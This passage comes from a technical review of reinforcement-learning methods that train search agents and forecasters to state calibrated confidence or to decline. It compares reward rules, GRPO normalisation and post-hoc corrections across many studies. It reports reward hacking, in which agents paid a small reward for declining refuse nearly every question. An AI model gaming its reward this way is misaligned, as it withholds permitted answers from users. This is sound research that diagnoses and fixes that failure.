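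These figures are weaker evidence of calibration than they look because they cover only answered questions, and the trained models answer easier questions. LLaMA's precision on Natural Questions was about 43% with prompting and 69% after training. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence on answered questions rose from about 75% to 88%, so ECE fell only because precision rose faster. By the same estimate, Qwen's average confidence fell from 87% to 83%. *CalibraRL* does not report ECE for TruthRL, so a fixed penalty might have lowered it just as much.

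### When a small reward for declining takes over

Training pushes search agents more strongly toward declining, because a refusal is much easier to produce than a successful search. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B agents on questions that require several facts, using the version of the payoff rule that rewards declining. Without that reward, an agent trained without preparatory fine-tuning answered 49.3% of test questions correctly. With a fixed reward of only 0.05 for declining, it declined 99.9% of them and answered none correctly.

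In theory, a reward of 0.05 for declining should make the agent decline only when its chance of success is below 5%. Zhang and colleagues call the rise in refusals reward hacking, but a more specific explanation is possible. GRPO divides each run's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so if seven of eight runs are wrong and one declines, the refusal gets an advantage of 2.65 whether its reward was 0.05 or 0.5. Such groups are common early in training, when most searches fail. As refusals increase, fewer runs attempt an answer, and correct answers become too rare to offset the reinforcement of refusals.

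Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) provide direct evidence for this explanation in *EchoSpec*. They trained search agents with a penalty of 0.1 for errors, which implies a threshold of 9%. Within 50 steps, the agents trained with the division were declining 61–79% of answerable questions. Without the division, the refusal rate changed steadily with the size of the penalty.

Preparatory fine-tuning also prevents the collapse. When Zhang and colleagues first trained the agent on 5,000 examples of successful searches by a stronger model, fixed payments for declining worked, although they cost many right answers. Their own method, AWA-RL, sets the payment separately for each question:

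1. Run an ordinary search agent on every training question several times and record its success rate $s$.
2. Pay $1-\max(s,0.05)^{\gamma}$ for declining that question. The setting $\gamma$, which they call courage, lies between 0 and 1.
3. Track how often the agent declines in each batch. If it declines more than the success rates predict, reduce the payment, down to −1 when it declines everything. If it declines too little, raise the payment.

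With $\gamma=0.2$, declining earns a reward of 0.02 on a question with a 90% success rate, 0.21 at 30%, and 0.45 at 5%. Zhang and colleagues treat $s^{\gamma}$ as the expected reward for attempting an answer, but the agent is right only with probability $s$. Before the batch correction, declining therefore has a higher expected reward than answering whenever the success rate is below about 25%. The scheme resembles a single threshold of 25%, but with a bigger difference in reward between answering and declining on very easy and very hard questions.

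The table gives results after preparatory fine-tuning, averaged over three question sets.

| Payment for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma=0.2$ | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

This was AWA-RL's best setting. It cut wrong answers by nearly 16 points and right answers by only 2.3. A fixed reward of 0.2 left about as many wrong answers but cut right answers by 6.4 points, so adjusting the reward helped. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the success rates and how much from the batch correction.

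AWA-RL also avoided the collapse when the agent had no preparatory fine-tuning, raising precision from 50.0% to 59.1% but lowering accuracy from 49.3% to 45.9%. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had a much less predictable effect. When these questions made up 30% of the data, the agent declined 52% of test questions without preparatory fine-tuning and 2% with it.

In tests by Yang and colleagues, the released AWA-RL model refused at most 1.1% of ordinary questions and none of those whose supporting evidence they had removed. On one set of questions with the evidence removed, about 60% of the model's runs ended with a request for a fifth search when the limit was four. Raising the limit to eight increased refusals to only 0.5%. The released weights may come from a different setting, or refusing may depend on the original prompt and search engine. A developer who downloads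 such a model should measure its refusals before relying on them.

### Refusals that follow the evidence

A model can decline often but at the wrong times. To test this, Yang and colleagues hid the passages that stated an answer and checked repeatedly that the retriever could no longer find any. With a prompt that allowed refusals, Qwen2.5-7B declined 47% of these questions before Search-R1 training. After at most 100 training steps, it declined 3–14%, depending on the random seed.

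All the models in this comparison declined only 5–10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available, so even at the 47% rate, most refusals had little to do with the missing passage. Accuracy-only training removed refusals that were already poorly targeted, and restoring the old rate would not by itself make the agent more reliable.

A search agent can also fail to decline because it finds what looks like plenty of support. Yang and colleagues added paraphrased copies of one false claim to a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages and left the true source in place. One copy changed 29–48% of previously correct answers to the false one. Eight copies changed 58–73%, across five base models and seven search agents trained by reinforcement learning. In the Judge Day example, eight websites that copied "Alabama" from one another would have much the same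 effect.

The false copies misled agents mainly by causing them to stop searching early. Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches per question in the original collection and 1.89 with eight false copies. Among three agents that Yang and colleagues examined in detail, the share of runs that reached the true source fell from 53–72% with one copy to 20–31% with eight. Eight copies misled agents no more often than one in runs that found the true source, but 70–85% of the time in runs that did not. Yang and colleagues did not measure stated confidence, but an agent that counts eight copies as eight independent sources will probably also be overconfident.

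Their training method, EchoSpec, creates several versions of each question's document collection. Some contain extra copies of the true source or of a bare claim, which may be true or false. In others, the source itself has changed, or is missing and the right response is to decline. The true and false claims have the same wording apart from the answer, so the agent can't learn to recognise false ones by their style. The agent first learns from examples of searches that continue past the copies, and then trains by reinforcement learning with this reward:

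| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, with the source found | 1 |
| Declining when the source is missing | 1 |
| Right answer, without the source | 0.25 |
| Declining an answerable question | 0 |
| Wrong response | −0.1 |

On an answerable question, the agent should answer if its chance of being right is above 9% when it has found the source, or above 29% when it has not. A separate bonus for retrieving the source and the pages that lead to it encourages further searching. The agent gets this bonus whether or not it then answers, so the bonus doesn't change either threshold.

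With Qwen2.5-7B, EchoSpec cut the share of correct answers that eight false copies overturned from 59% to 29%. Accuracy with the copies present rose from 5.5% to 16.7%, which is still low. The agent declined 38% of questions when evidence was missing and 28% when it was intact, so its refusals still depended only weakly on what it could find. Llama-3.1-8B learned the distinction better, declining 52.5% and 25.0% respectively. On seven ordinary question sets, the Qwen agent had higher precision than Search-R1 (47.1% versus 38.4%) but lower accuracy (34.9% versus 38.4%).

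### Letting the user choose the threshold

All these methods set the balance between errors and refusals during training, but a student checking a trivia answer and a lawyer checking a court record need different thresholds for answering. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* tried to train a single model to work at any threshold by putting a random threshold $t$ in each prompt and applying the payoff rule, but the model's error rate hardly changed with the threshold.

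He et al. attribute this failure to GRPO's division, which cancels the difference between a large penalty and a small one in most groups. Sampling 16 responses per question instead of 8 did not help. Removing the division restores the difference, but a penalty of 9 at a threshold of 90% can then dominate training. Their method, RLEC, therefore multiplies every reward by $(1-t)^b$. A right answer gets $(1-t)^b$, a wrong one gets $-t(1-t)^{b-1}$, and declining still gets 0.

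The factor is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't change the threshold. At $t=0.9$, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −9 when $b=0$, compared with 0.1 and −0.9 when $b=1$. RLEC raises $b$ steadily from 0 to 1, which gives the model a strong signal early in training and more stable updates later. When He and colleagues kept $b$ at 1 throughout, the model did not learn to distinguish the thresholds. When they kept it at 0, the model did learn to distinguish them, but its refusal rate fluctuated sharply.

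Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 HotpotQA questions with some of the evidence removed. The prompt included a confidence target between 0% and 90% and an instruction to answer only if the model was at least that confident. On eight sets of test questions, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased refusals from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on answered questions from about 68% to 81%.

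The model therefore follows the target but misses the highest one by about 9 points on average. This understates the problem, because if every answer had at least a 90% chance of being right, some would be nearly certain and average accuracy would be above 90%. The misses were concentrated in obscure facts. The model met every target on grade-school mathematics, but it fell short by 38 points on average on SimpleQA-Verified, where it could answer only about 5% of questions correctly. Practice on mathematics and supplied documents did not teach it to recognise which facts it didn't know.

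He and colleagues also trained models with RLCR and had a program discard answers whose stated confidence was below the target $t$. To compare the methods, they scored a right answer $1-t$ and a wrong one $-t$, then averaged the scores over ten targets. This average is roughly half the average RLCR reward.

| Model and question set | Accuracy-only | RLCR with a cut-off | RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, all questions | 0.167 | 0.235 | 0.214 |
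| 4B, HotpotQA | 0.237 | 0.255 | 0.264 |
| 30B, all questions | 0.195 | 0.236 | 0.261 |
| 30B, HotpotQA | 0.222 | 0.218 | 0.258 |

RLCR did better overall with the smaller model, while RLEC did better overall with the larger model and also did better on HotpotQA. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

RLEC also appears to meet its targets much more closely at 4B, with an average shortfall of 0.013 against RLCR's 0.090. Most of that gap probably comes from the scoring used by He and colleagues, which counts accuracy as zero when a model answers nothing. A model that declined every question at the 90% target but met the other nine targets would have an average shortfall of exactly 0.090, which is RLCR's result on four of the eight question sets. The small RLCR model seems to have almost never stated 90% confidence, which is excessive caution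 rather than overconfidence.

RLEC's clearer advantage is fine control over when the model declines. The RLCR model stated its confidence only in tenths, so a cut-off of 72% had the same effect as one of 80%. RLEC's refusals on competition mathematics changed fairly smoothly as the target rose in steps of one percentage point, even up to 95%, beyond the range used in training.

### When to ask for a number and when for a refusal

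A numerical confidence estimate is the better default when several people or programs will use the same answers, or when a reviewer has to decide which answers to check first. Software can turn the estimate into a refusal at any threshold, but it can't recover the estimate from a refusal. A developer can also use recent results to correct the estimates without retraining the model. The estimates have to vary, however, because a search agent that states only 0% or 100% gives users no more information than one that either answers or declines.

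Declining makes more sense than stating a confidence when the answer goes straight to someone who will act on it and it is known how much harm an error would do. A customer asking about a returns period can't do much with "60 days, 55% confidence". If a wrong answer costs the shop three times as much as a right one is worth, the assistant should decline when its confidence is below 75%. A program can apply that cut-off to the confidence stated by a model trained with RLCR. This is usually safer than training the model to decline, because the threshold stays adjustable and there is no risk of a badly set reward leading the model to refuse everything. A target in the prompt, as in RLEC, is useful when users need different thresholds but the product can't display or process a number.

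To teach a model to decline, the developer should start from one that already searches competently, leave out GRPO's division, and report right, wrong and declined answers separately. The test set should include the same questions with and without the documents needed to answer them, since a model that declines usefully will do so much more often when those documents are missing.

The developer also has to decide how to score replies that are neither answers nor refusals, such as clarifying questions. For the question about Judge Day, the most helpful reply is "Which Judge Day do you mean?", but the scoring rule would give it 0, the same as "I don't know". With a threshold of 50%, an agent with a 60% chance of being right would score higher on average by answering "Ohio". To encourage clarifying questions, the developer has to add a separate reward for those that resolve a real ambiguity,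 and that reward needs the same checks as any other reward for not answering.

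## Training forecasters that read retrieved news

Most of the questions so far had a known answer, which a perfect reader with the right documents could have given with 100% confidence. In forecasting, even a perfect reader of every article published by the question's date would still be unsure. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question dated 3 December 2025, on whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire agreement before March 2026. The prompt contained summaries of ten news articles. In one, an American official said that only "minor details" remained, and in another, Russia ruled out major concessions.

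Forecasting is a demanding test of calibration because the evidence is real, incomplete and often contradictory, and the model has to answer before the outcome is known. A model can't do well by stating only 0% or 100%, as some of Xuan and colleagues' search agents seem to have done, because the evidence for many events supports a probability in between. Even a forecaster who knows that each event has a 70% chance of happening gets an average Brier score of 0.21, so a score is hard to interpret without a simple forecast for comparison. In Turtel and colleagues' test set, 28.5% of the events happened, and a forecaster who gave that figure every time would score 0.204.

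### Event probabilities and answer confidence

The ceasefire question specifies an event, and the model gives the probability that it will happen. Other forecasting questions are free-form, such as who Ukraine's next prime minister will be, and the model has to choose a name and state its confidence in it.

The expected squared error is again $p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$, where $p$ is now the event's chance of happening given the evidence and $q$ is the model's forecast. With a free-form question, $p$ is the chance that the model's answer is correct, so the model can remove the first term by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong. It can't do this when the event is fixed, so only better evidence can reduce that term. Suppose the evidence so far leaves the event at 50%, and one more search would move it to 80% or 20% with equal probability. The search lowers the expected penalty from 0.25 to 0.16.

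For a fixed event, a forecast of 30% already implies the answer "no" with 70% confidence. A proper score therefore rewards both accuracy and calibration without a separate term for correctness. Log loss is also safe here, although it encourages models to give up on free-form questions.

AUROC and ECE also have different meanings for forecasts. AUROC is the chance that an event that happened received a higher probability than one that didn't, and ECE compares forecast probabilities with how often the events happened.

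### Making questions from old news

Waiting for events to happen would make training very slow, so researchers use past events and hide later news from the model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways the outcome can leak. Feature leakage occurs when the model's input contains later information, and parametric leakage occurs when the outcome was in its original training data.

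The defence against parametric leakage is to use events that happened after the model's training data ended. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, avoid live search engines to guard against feature leakage, because publishers edit old articles and later events affect search rankings. They use fixed monthly snapshots of news sites and allow only articles from at least a month before the question's resolution date. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gave some models a tool for reading Wikipedia revisions.

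The question itself can also give away the answer. Chandak and colleagues dealt with this while building OpenForesight, their training set:

1. They collected 248,321 English-language articles that five news outlets had published between June 2023 and April 2025.
2. DeepSeek-V3 wrote up to three questions per article, about 745,000 in all, each with a short answer copied from the article.
3. A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, rejected 60% of them, mostly because the article did not clearly settle the question. It then chose the best remaining question from each article.
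4. The same model rewrote questions that revealed their answers. More than 40% of the chosen questions had contained the answer word for word. A text search caught those that the rewriting had missed.
5. The researchers removed numerical answers and events from before 2024, which left 52,183 questions.

Creating the training set cost about $2,200. When Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 30,000 unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting. After they removed the leaked answers, training improved its forecasting, and 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than 30,000 with only the leaks removed. The 2026 conference version of the paper, *Curating the Future*, puts more emphasis on this need for curation.

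Some hints probably remain. For example, a question generated from an article about a new prime minister presupposes an appointment, which a real forecaster could not take for granted. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by generating yes-or-no questions only from news published before the forecast date. A separate model then reads later news to determine the outcome. This model can make mistakes, and the researchers discard events it cannot resolve confidently.

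News outlets also report some events late, so an article from before the supposed resolution date can contain the answer. For their test set, Chandak and colleagues had a model with web search find the earliest date on which each answer was known, then checked the remaining questions by hand. This process was too expensive to use on the training set.

### Free-form forecasts with five news passages

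Chandak and colleagues split about a million articles into 512-token passages and retrieved the five most relevant to each question. During training, the model received a random number of these passages, from zero to five, so that it would learn to handle varying amounts of evidence. The main model was again Qwen3-8B, trained with GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

They compared three rewards: accuracy alone, what they call the Brier score, and the sum of the two. Their Brier score is the RLCR reward, so it already contains a term for correctness. The combined reward is

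$$y+\bigl[y-(q-y)^2\bigr]=2\left[y-\tfrac12(q-y)^2\right]$$

which is the weighted squared-error reward with $k=1/2$, doubled. The experiment therefore compares weights of 1 and 1/2, both of which are safe in theory.

On 207 validation questions, the accuracy-only model's average RLCR reward was negative, worse than if it had stated 0% confidence every time. The Brier-only model was much better calibrated but gained less accuracy. It answered "Unknown" with nearly zero confidence about 40% of the time, since RLCR gives almost no reward for a guess with accurately low confidence. The model trained with the combined reward answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time. It was the most accurate of the three and matched the Brier-only model on the RLCR reward. With so few questions, an accuracy difference of two or three points could be chance, but the drop in "Unknown" answers from 40% to 4%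 is too large to be. The result supports using a smaller $k$ when most questions are hard, as they were here, where the untrained model answered only 19% correctly.

Retrieval raised accuracy by 9–18% across model families and sizes, a gain that requires no training on forecasting. Retrieving more than five passages added little. In a separate experiment with 20,000 free-form questions, training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by only three points, from 19.3% to 22.4%, but raised its average RLCR reward from −0.009 to 0.086.

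Part of that second gain came from lower confidence overall. The untrained model would have scored 0.037 by stating 19% confidence every time, so this simple correction could have produced nearly half of the improvement. But the trained model scored higher than 0.050, the maximum for a constant confidence at its accuracy, so its confidence also helped separate right forecasts from wrong ones. Training can improve accuracy much more when the starting model is weaker. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 25 points on the test set.

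Training on free-form questions and training on yes-or-no questions seem to build partly separate skills. Training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions raised the free-form reward only to 0.004, and training on free-form questions alone did not help with yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The final model, OpenForecaster-8B, was trained on both, using the combined reward for free-form questions and the ordinary Brier score for yes-or-no questions. It earned a higher RLCR reward than GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model, on 302 free-form test questions, but did clearly worse on 449 Metaculus questions.

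The improvement in calibration carried over to SimpleQA and to two sets of exam-style questions, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The model answered all three without retrieved documents, so these results show transfer to other subjects but don't test transfer to other kinds of evidence.

In tests of whether its forecasts on related questions fit together, inconsistency fell by 15% on one measure and 4% on another, according to an appendix. The main text reports larger drops of 44% and 19%. The appendix also shows that inconsistency rose by 46% and 37% on the simplest check, which is whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

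### Five scoring rules on the same model

For fixed events, training on a proper score alone has worked well. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with log loss on 5,120 yes-or-no questions. On 293 Metaculus questions, its Brier score fell from 0.247, hardly better than always saying 50%, to 0.179, and its ECE fell from 0.218 to 0.104. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the model before this training lowered the Brier score only to 0.239 and did not improve ECE, which was 0.229. An earlier 14-billion-parameter model in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reached an ECE of 0.042 by combining seven forecasts. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, GPT-OSS-120B slightly outperformed frontier models after training on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions.

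These studies differ in too many ways to show which proper score works best. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel and colleagues varied only the score. They trained GPT-OSS-120B for 200 steps on 7,076 questions and tested it on 965 others, with five forecasts per question. The prompts included dated summaries of retrieved news, but the models could not search for more.

All five rules give the highest expected reward for forecasting the true probability, but they differ in how strongly they push a wrong forecast towards it. As with the safe rewards for free-form answers, the slope of the expected reward is the error $p-q$ multiplied by a weight $w(q)$. This weight is constant for the Brier score and $1/(q(1-q))$ for log loss, so log loss pushes hardest near 0% and 100%. The spherical score is a smooth, bounded alternative. The Beta family lets a designer choose where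 to put the weight. Beta(2,8) concentrates it on low probabilities and Beta(8,8) around 50%. The first column of figures, calculated from the formulas, compares the push at 10% with the push at 50% for an error of the same size.

| Reward | Push at 10% relative to 50% | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 2.8 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 1 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
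| Spherical | 0.5 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 12 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.0008 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| Untrained | – | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

The Brier reward gave the best Brier score and AUROC, and log loss gave the best ECE. With unlimited data and training, a sufficiently flexible model would reach the true probability under any of the rules. In 200 steps, it gets closer where the reward differs more between nearby forecasts. GRPO adds to the difference between rules because it compares the rewards of eight sampled forecasts, and the gaps between those rewards depend on the rule. Under Beta(8,8), forecasts of 5% and 15% for the same event earn almost the same reward. Most events in this set didn't happen, so many good forecasts are low. This probably explains why Beta(8,8) had the worst ECE and the two rules whose rewards change most around 10% had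 the best.

The comparison between the Brier score and log loss is less settled than it looks in the table. Turtel and colleagues repeated those two runs with three random seeds each. The log-loss runs had a better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662) and ECE (0.043 against 0.066), while AUROC was 0.7395 for both. ECE varied from 0.031 to 0.063 among the log-loss runs alone.

Log loss and the Brier reward differed more consistently in the kinds of error they reduced. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide the improvement into less bias, less random noise and more use of relevant information. Across the three seeds, log loss reduced bias and noise more, while the Brier reward led to greater use of relevant information. They suggest that a low-noise forecaster suits decisions based on a single forecast, while noise matters less when a system averages several. Log loss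 is probably the better starting point for a developer who wants low ECE from one forecast per question. The stated probability needs limits to keep the penalty finite, and Turtel and colleagues used 0.1% and 99.9%.

### Search agents that forecast at several dates

All these models were given their news articles. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment in which an agent searches for news itself. The environment contains 1,568 past events from the prediction market Polymarket and 18.8 million dated news articles. The agent forecasts each event at several dates before the outcome. At each date, it can search and read only the articles available by then, and it can run Python code.

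The Brier scores here add up the squared errors over every possible outcome, so they range from 0 to 2, and a yes-or-no question scores twice as high as before. Giving all outcomes equal probability scores 0.771 on the 230 test events, and the market's prices score 0.498. Ye and colleagues tested twelve models without training them to forecast, and the tools improved the scores of all twelve. GPT-5.5's score, for example, fell from 0.698 to 0.564. With tools, the average score across models improved from 0.670 early in an event to 0.606 late in it, while forecasts without tools barely changed.

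*Forecast-Dojo* used supervised fine-tuning, rather than a scoring rule, to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate the research of a 235-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's Brier score fell from 0.924 to 0.749, its accuracy rose from 34.8% to 42.8%, and it used tools more than twice as often. But before training it scored worse than it would have by giving every answer equal probability, and afterwards it scored only slightly better than that. On yes-or-no questions its score after training was 0.539, still worse than the 0.5 it would have got by always saying 50%.

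*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same environment for reinforcement learning. Its agent, AlphaBet, starts from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, and trains on 1,028 events at 3,965 event dates. The reward is the negative Brier score at each date, plus penalties for invalid output. The final outcome can be used to score every forecast for an event because a proper score favours the best probability given the evidence at the time. Forecasts of 40% in January and 80% in March can both be right if the evidence changed between them.

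FutureX, the second test in the table, is a separate set of forecasting questions. BLF is a prompting method in which the untrained model keeps a written record of its beliefs and averages four attempts.

| Agent based on GLM-4.5-Air | Forecast-Dojo: accuracy, Brier | FutureX: accuracy, Brier |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.6%, 0.731 | 51.3%, 0.612 |
| BLF | 45.8%, 0.671 | 51.1%, 0.592 |
| OpenForecaster's training method | 42.8%, 0.765 | 52.6%, 0.583 |
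| AlphaBet, one date per event | 47.2%, 0.668 | 53.2%, 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, several dates with notebook | 49.3%, 0.630 | 55.2%, 0.545 |
| AlphaBet, several dates without notebook | 50.5%, 0.626 | 57.9%, 0.528 |

The best version performed nearly as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Forecast-Dojo but much worse than the market, whose prices may have reflected information from outside the news archive.

An agent can forecast poorly because it failed to find the right evidence or because it drew the wrong probability from what it found. To separate the two causes, Ye and colleagues saved the articles each agent had retrieved and gave them to models that could not search. The table shows the models' Brier scores.

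| Model reading the articles | No articles | Untrained agent's articles | AlphaBet's articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained GLM-4.5-Air | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| AlphaBet | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Retrieval by the untrained agent lowered the untrained model's score by 0.099 (lower is better). With the same articles, training lowered the score by a further 0.060, and AlphaBet's better searches lowered it by another 0.014. More than half of the 0.060 improvement also appeared when the models had no articles, so much of what AlphaBet learned was how to forecast better without them. The rest suggests that it also learned to use the articles better. The search improvement was small but real, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a GPT-5.6 model also forecast better from AlphaBet's articles.

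Training on several dates per event, rather than one, helped most with early forecasts. It lowered the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before an event closed and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days. Both versions had the same number of updates, but the version with several dates was trained on almost four times as many different situations, which may explain the gain.

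The best agent makes a new forecast at each date from the news available then, rather than revising its earlier forecasts. A version that kept a notebook of its beliefs between dates did no better, probably because training never rewarded a note for improving a later forecast. In *Forecast-Dojo*, a notebook improved the Brier score of only six of the twelve models, though it cut the cost of research by a median of 24% among the five proprietary models.

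When Ye and colleagues retrained the same base model with OpenForecaster's method, its Forecast-Dojo score got worse. They point out that the resulting agent searched less. The format of its forecasts may also have hurt its score. The agent gives one answer and a confidence, and the scoring program divides the remaining probability equally among the other outcomes. If three candidates have chances of 50%, 45% and 5%, an agent that correctly reports 50% for the first is scored as if it had forecast 50%, 25% and 25%, which worsens its expected Brier score from 0.545 to 0.625. When the possible outcomes are known, the model should give a probability for each.

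AlphaBet also provides a direct test of GRPO's division by the spread of rewards in a search agent. Ye and colleagues prove that in large groups, division shifts the probability that training favours for outcome $k$ from $p_k$ to roughly

$$\tilde p_k\propto\frac{p_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the spread of the rewards when that outcome occurs. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the sampled forecasts vary slightly around 70%. Their Brier rewards are about 2.3 times as spread out when the event fails to happen as when it happens. Division cancels that difference, and the favoured forecast becomes 84%. As the model moves towards 84%, the target moves further still.

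In the experiment, the agent trained with division had a Brier score of 0.763, compared with 0.673 for the agent trained without it, and its forecasts were too extreme. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. Division may still have contributed when Xuan and colleagues' search agents lost accuracy under RLCR, because those agents, unlike an agent forecasting a fixed event, could give up on a question.

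## Whether training improves calibration more than prompting does

Most studies of calibration training compare a trained model with the untrained version under an ordinary prompt. This can show that training improves calibration, but not that it works better than a better prompt or a correction fitted to the model's past results, both of which require far less compute.

### A fair test

A fair test keeps the model, the documents and the answer checker the same and compares four set-ups:

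1. A plain prompt that asks for an answer and a confidence.
2. The best available prompt, which the developer picks using questions outside the test set.
3. The best prompt with a fitted correction. The developer runs the model on a few hundred held-out questions, fits a formula that turns stated confidence into observed accuracy, and applies it to the test questions.
4. Training, with the best prompt still in place.

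The trained model should get a fitted correction too, because anyone who can train a model can also correct it afterwards. If training raises accuracy, the test should also include a version trained only for accuracy on the same data, since higher accuracy alone lowers an overconfident model's ECE. None of the retrieval and search studies below includes all of these set-ups, but each includes some.

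### How much a correction achieves alone

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of the stated confidence $q$ by a constant $T$. Platt scaling uses a slope $a$ and an offset $b$ instead:

$$\text{logit}(q')=\frac{\text{logit}(q)}{T}\quad\text{or}\quad \text{logit}(q')=a\,\text{logit}(q)+b,\qquad \text{logit}(q)=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A third method, isotonic regression, fits a staircase that never goes down as confidence rises.

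The offset $b$ matters a lot for overconfident models. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when its confidence is 95%, and 30% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Platt scaling with $a=0.80$ and $b=-1.96$ corrects both. Temperature scaling can't lower the 80% to 30%, because no value of $T$ moves a confidence across 50%.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) shows the difference in two small models that answered without documents. It fitted each correction on half of the stated confidences and tested it on the other half. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

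| Model and questions | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQ-Open | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQ-Open | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 |

In the first three rows, temperature scaling reduced calibration error only to about 0.25 to 0.30, the error a model would get by stating 50% confidence in every answer and being right 20–25% of the time.

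In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) used isotonic regression to lower ECE from 0.618 to 0.029 on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. They then put the corrected confidence into the prompt of an agent that could answer from memory or search first for a reduced reward. If searching multiplies the reward by 0.9 and leads to a right answer 80% of the time, its expected reward is 0.72, so the agent should search unless its chance of answering correctly from memory is above 72%. An agent that states 95% when its true chance is 30% would skip searches it needs. Ding and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning would teach an agent this correction, because they think long training is more likely to make it memorise facts.

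These corrected ECEs are about as low as the best any trained model has reached, so a low ECE is weak evidence for training. However, corrections rarely improve the ranking of answers. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted Platt scaling to 22 model-task pairs, and the slope was always positive, so the order of the answers never changed. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), the best temperature for an accuracy-only model on medical questions was about 48. This temperature compressed confidences from a range of 50–100% to 50–62% without changing the ranking.

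*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) warns that most corrections move nearly every confidence close to the model's average accuracy. It favors temperature scaling because that preserves the ranking of the confidences, but Platt scaling also preserves it when the slope is positive. If the original confidences contained little information about which answers were correct, the corrected ones must fall in a narrow range to be well calibrated.

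Training therefore has to offer something else, such as a better ranking, more right answers, or calibration that holds on new kinds of questions, where the developer has no past results to fit. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) comes close to a fair test of combining training with corrections, although its tasks involve no retrieval. It applied the same corrections after ordinary reinforcement learning and after a version that rewards calibration. The version that rewards calibration usually had lower ECE, in one case 7.2% against 12.8%, but sometimes had higher ECE.

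### The same rules in the prompt and in training

NOVA provides the most closely matched comparison of prompting and training with retrieved documents. Liu and colleagues put their rules for handling bad passages into a prompt and tested both the untrained and trained models with it, so the difference between these two settings comes from training alone. Each cell below gives ECE and AUROC, averaged over four sets of questions. The last column gives the share of the total fall in ECE that came from the prompt alone.

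| Model | Plain prompt | Rules in prompt | Rules and training | Prompt's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.411, 0.605 | 0.314, 0.667 | 0.266, 0.751 | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366, 0.730 | 0.323, 0.697 | 0.264, 0.768 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407, 0.657 | 0.373, 0.615 | 0.311, 0.679 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437, 0.654 | 0.388, 0.571 | 0.344, 0.723 | 53% |

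Averaged over the models, the prompt accounts for about half of the improvement, so comparing the trained model with the plain prompt would have made the effect of training look about twice as large as it was.

The prompt's average share is also about half when the passages come from Contriever, a real retriever, but it varies much more between models. It is 86% for Qwen2.5-7B, 55% for Llama-3.1-8B, and about 14% for each of the two distilled reasoning models, so a prompt that works on one model may not work on another. The first two are ordinary instruction-following models, which may be better at applying written rules to untidy passages.

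Training's advantage over prompting is clearer in AUROC. The rules in the prompt lowered AUROC in three of the four models, while training raised it in all four. In the three models where AUROC fell, the prompt seems to have made the model more cautious overall without helping it identify which answers deserved caution. Applying the rules requires judging each passage correctly, and training improved those judgements by about 10% in the two instruction-following models and 5% in the distilled ones. Liu and colleagues do not claim that this improvement alone caused the better calibration.

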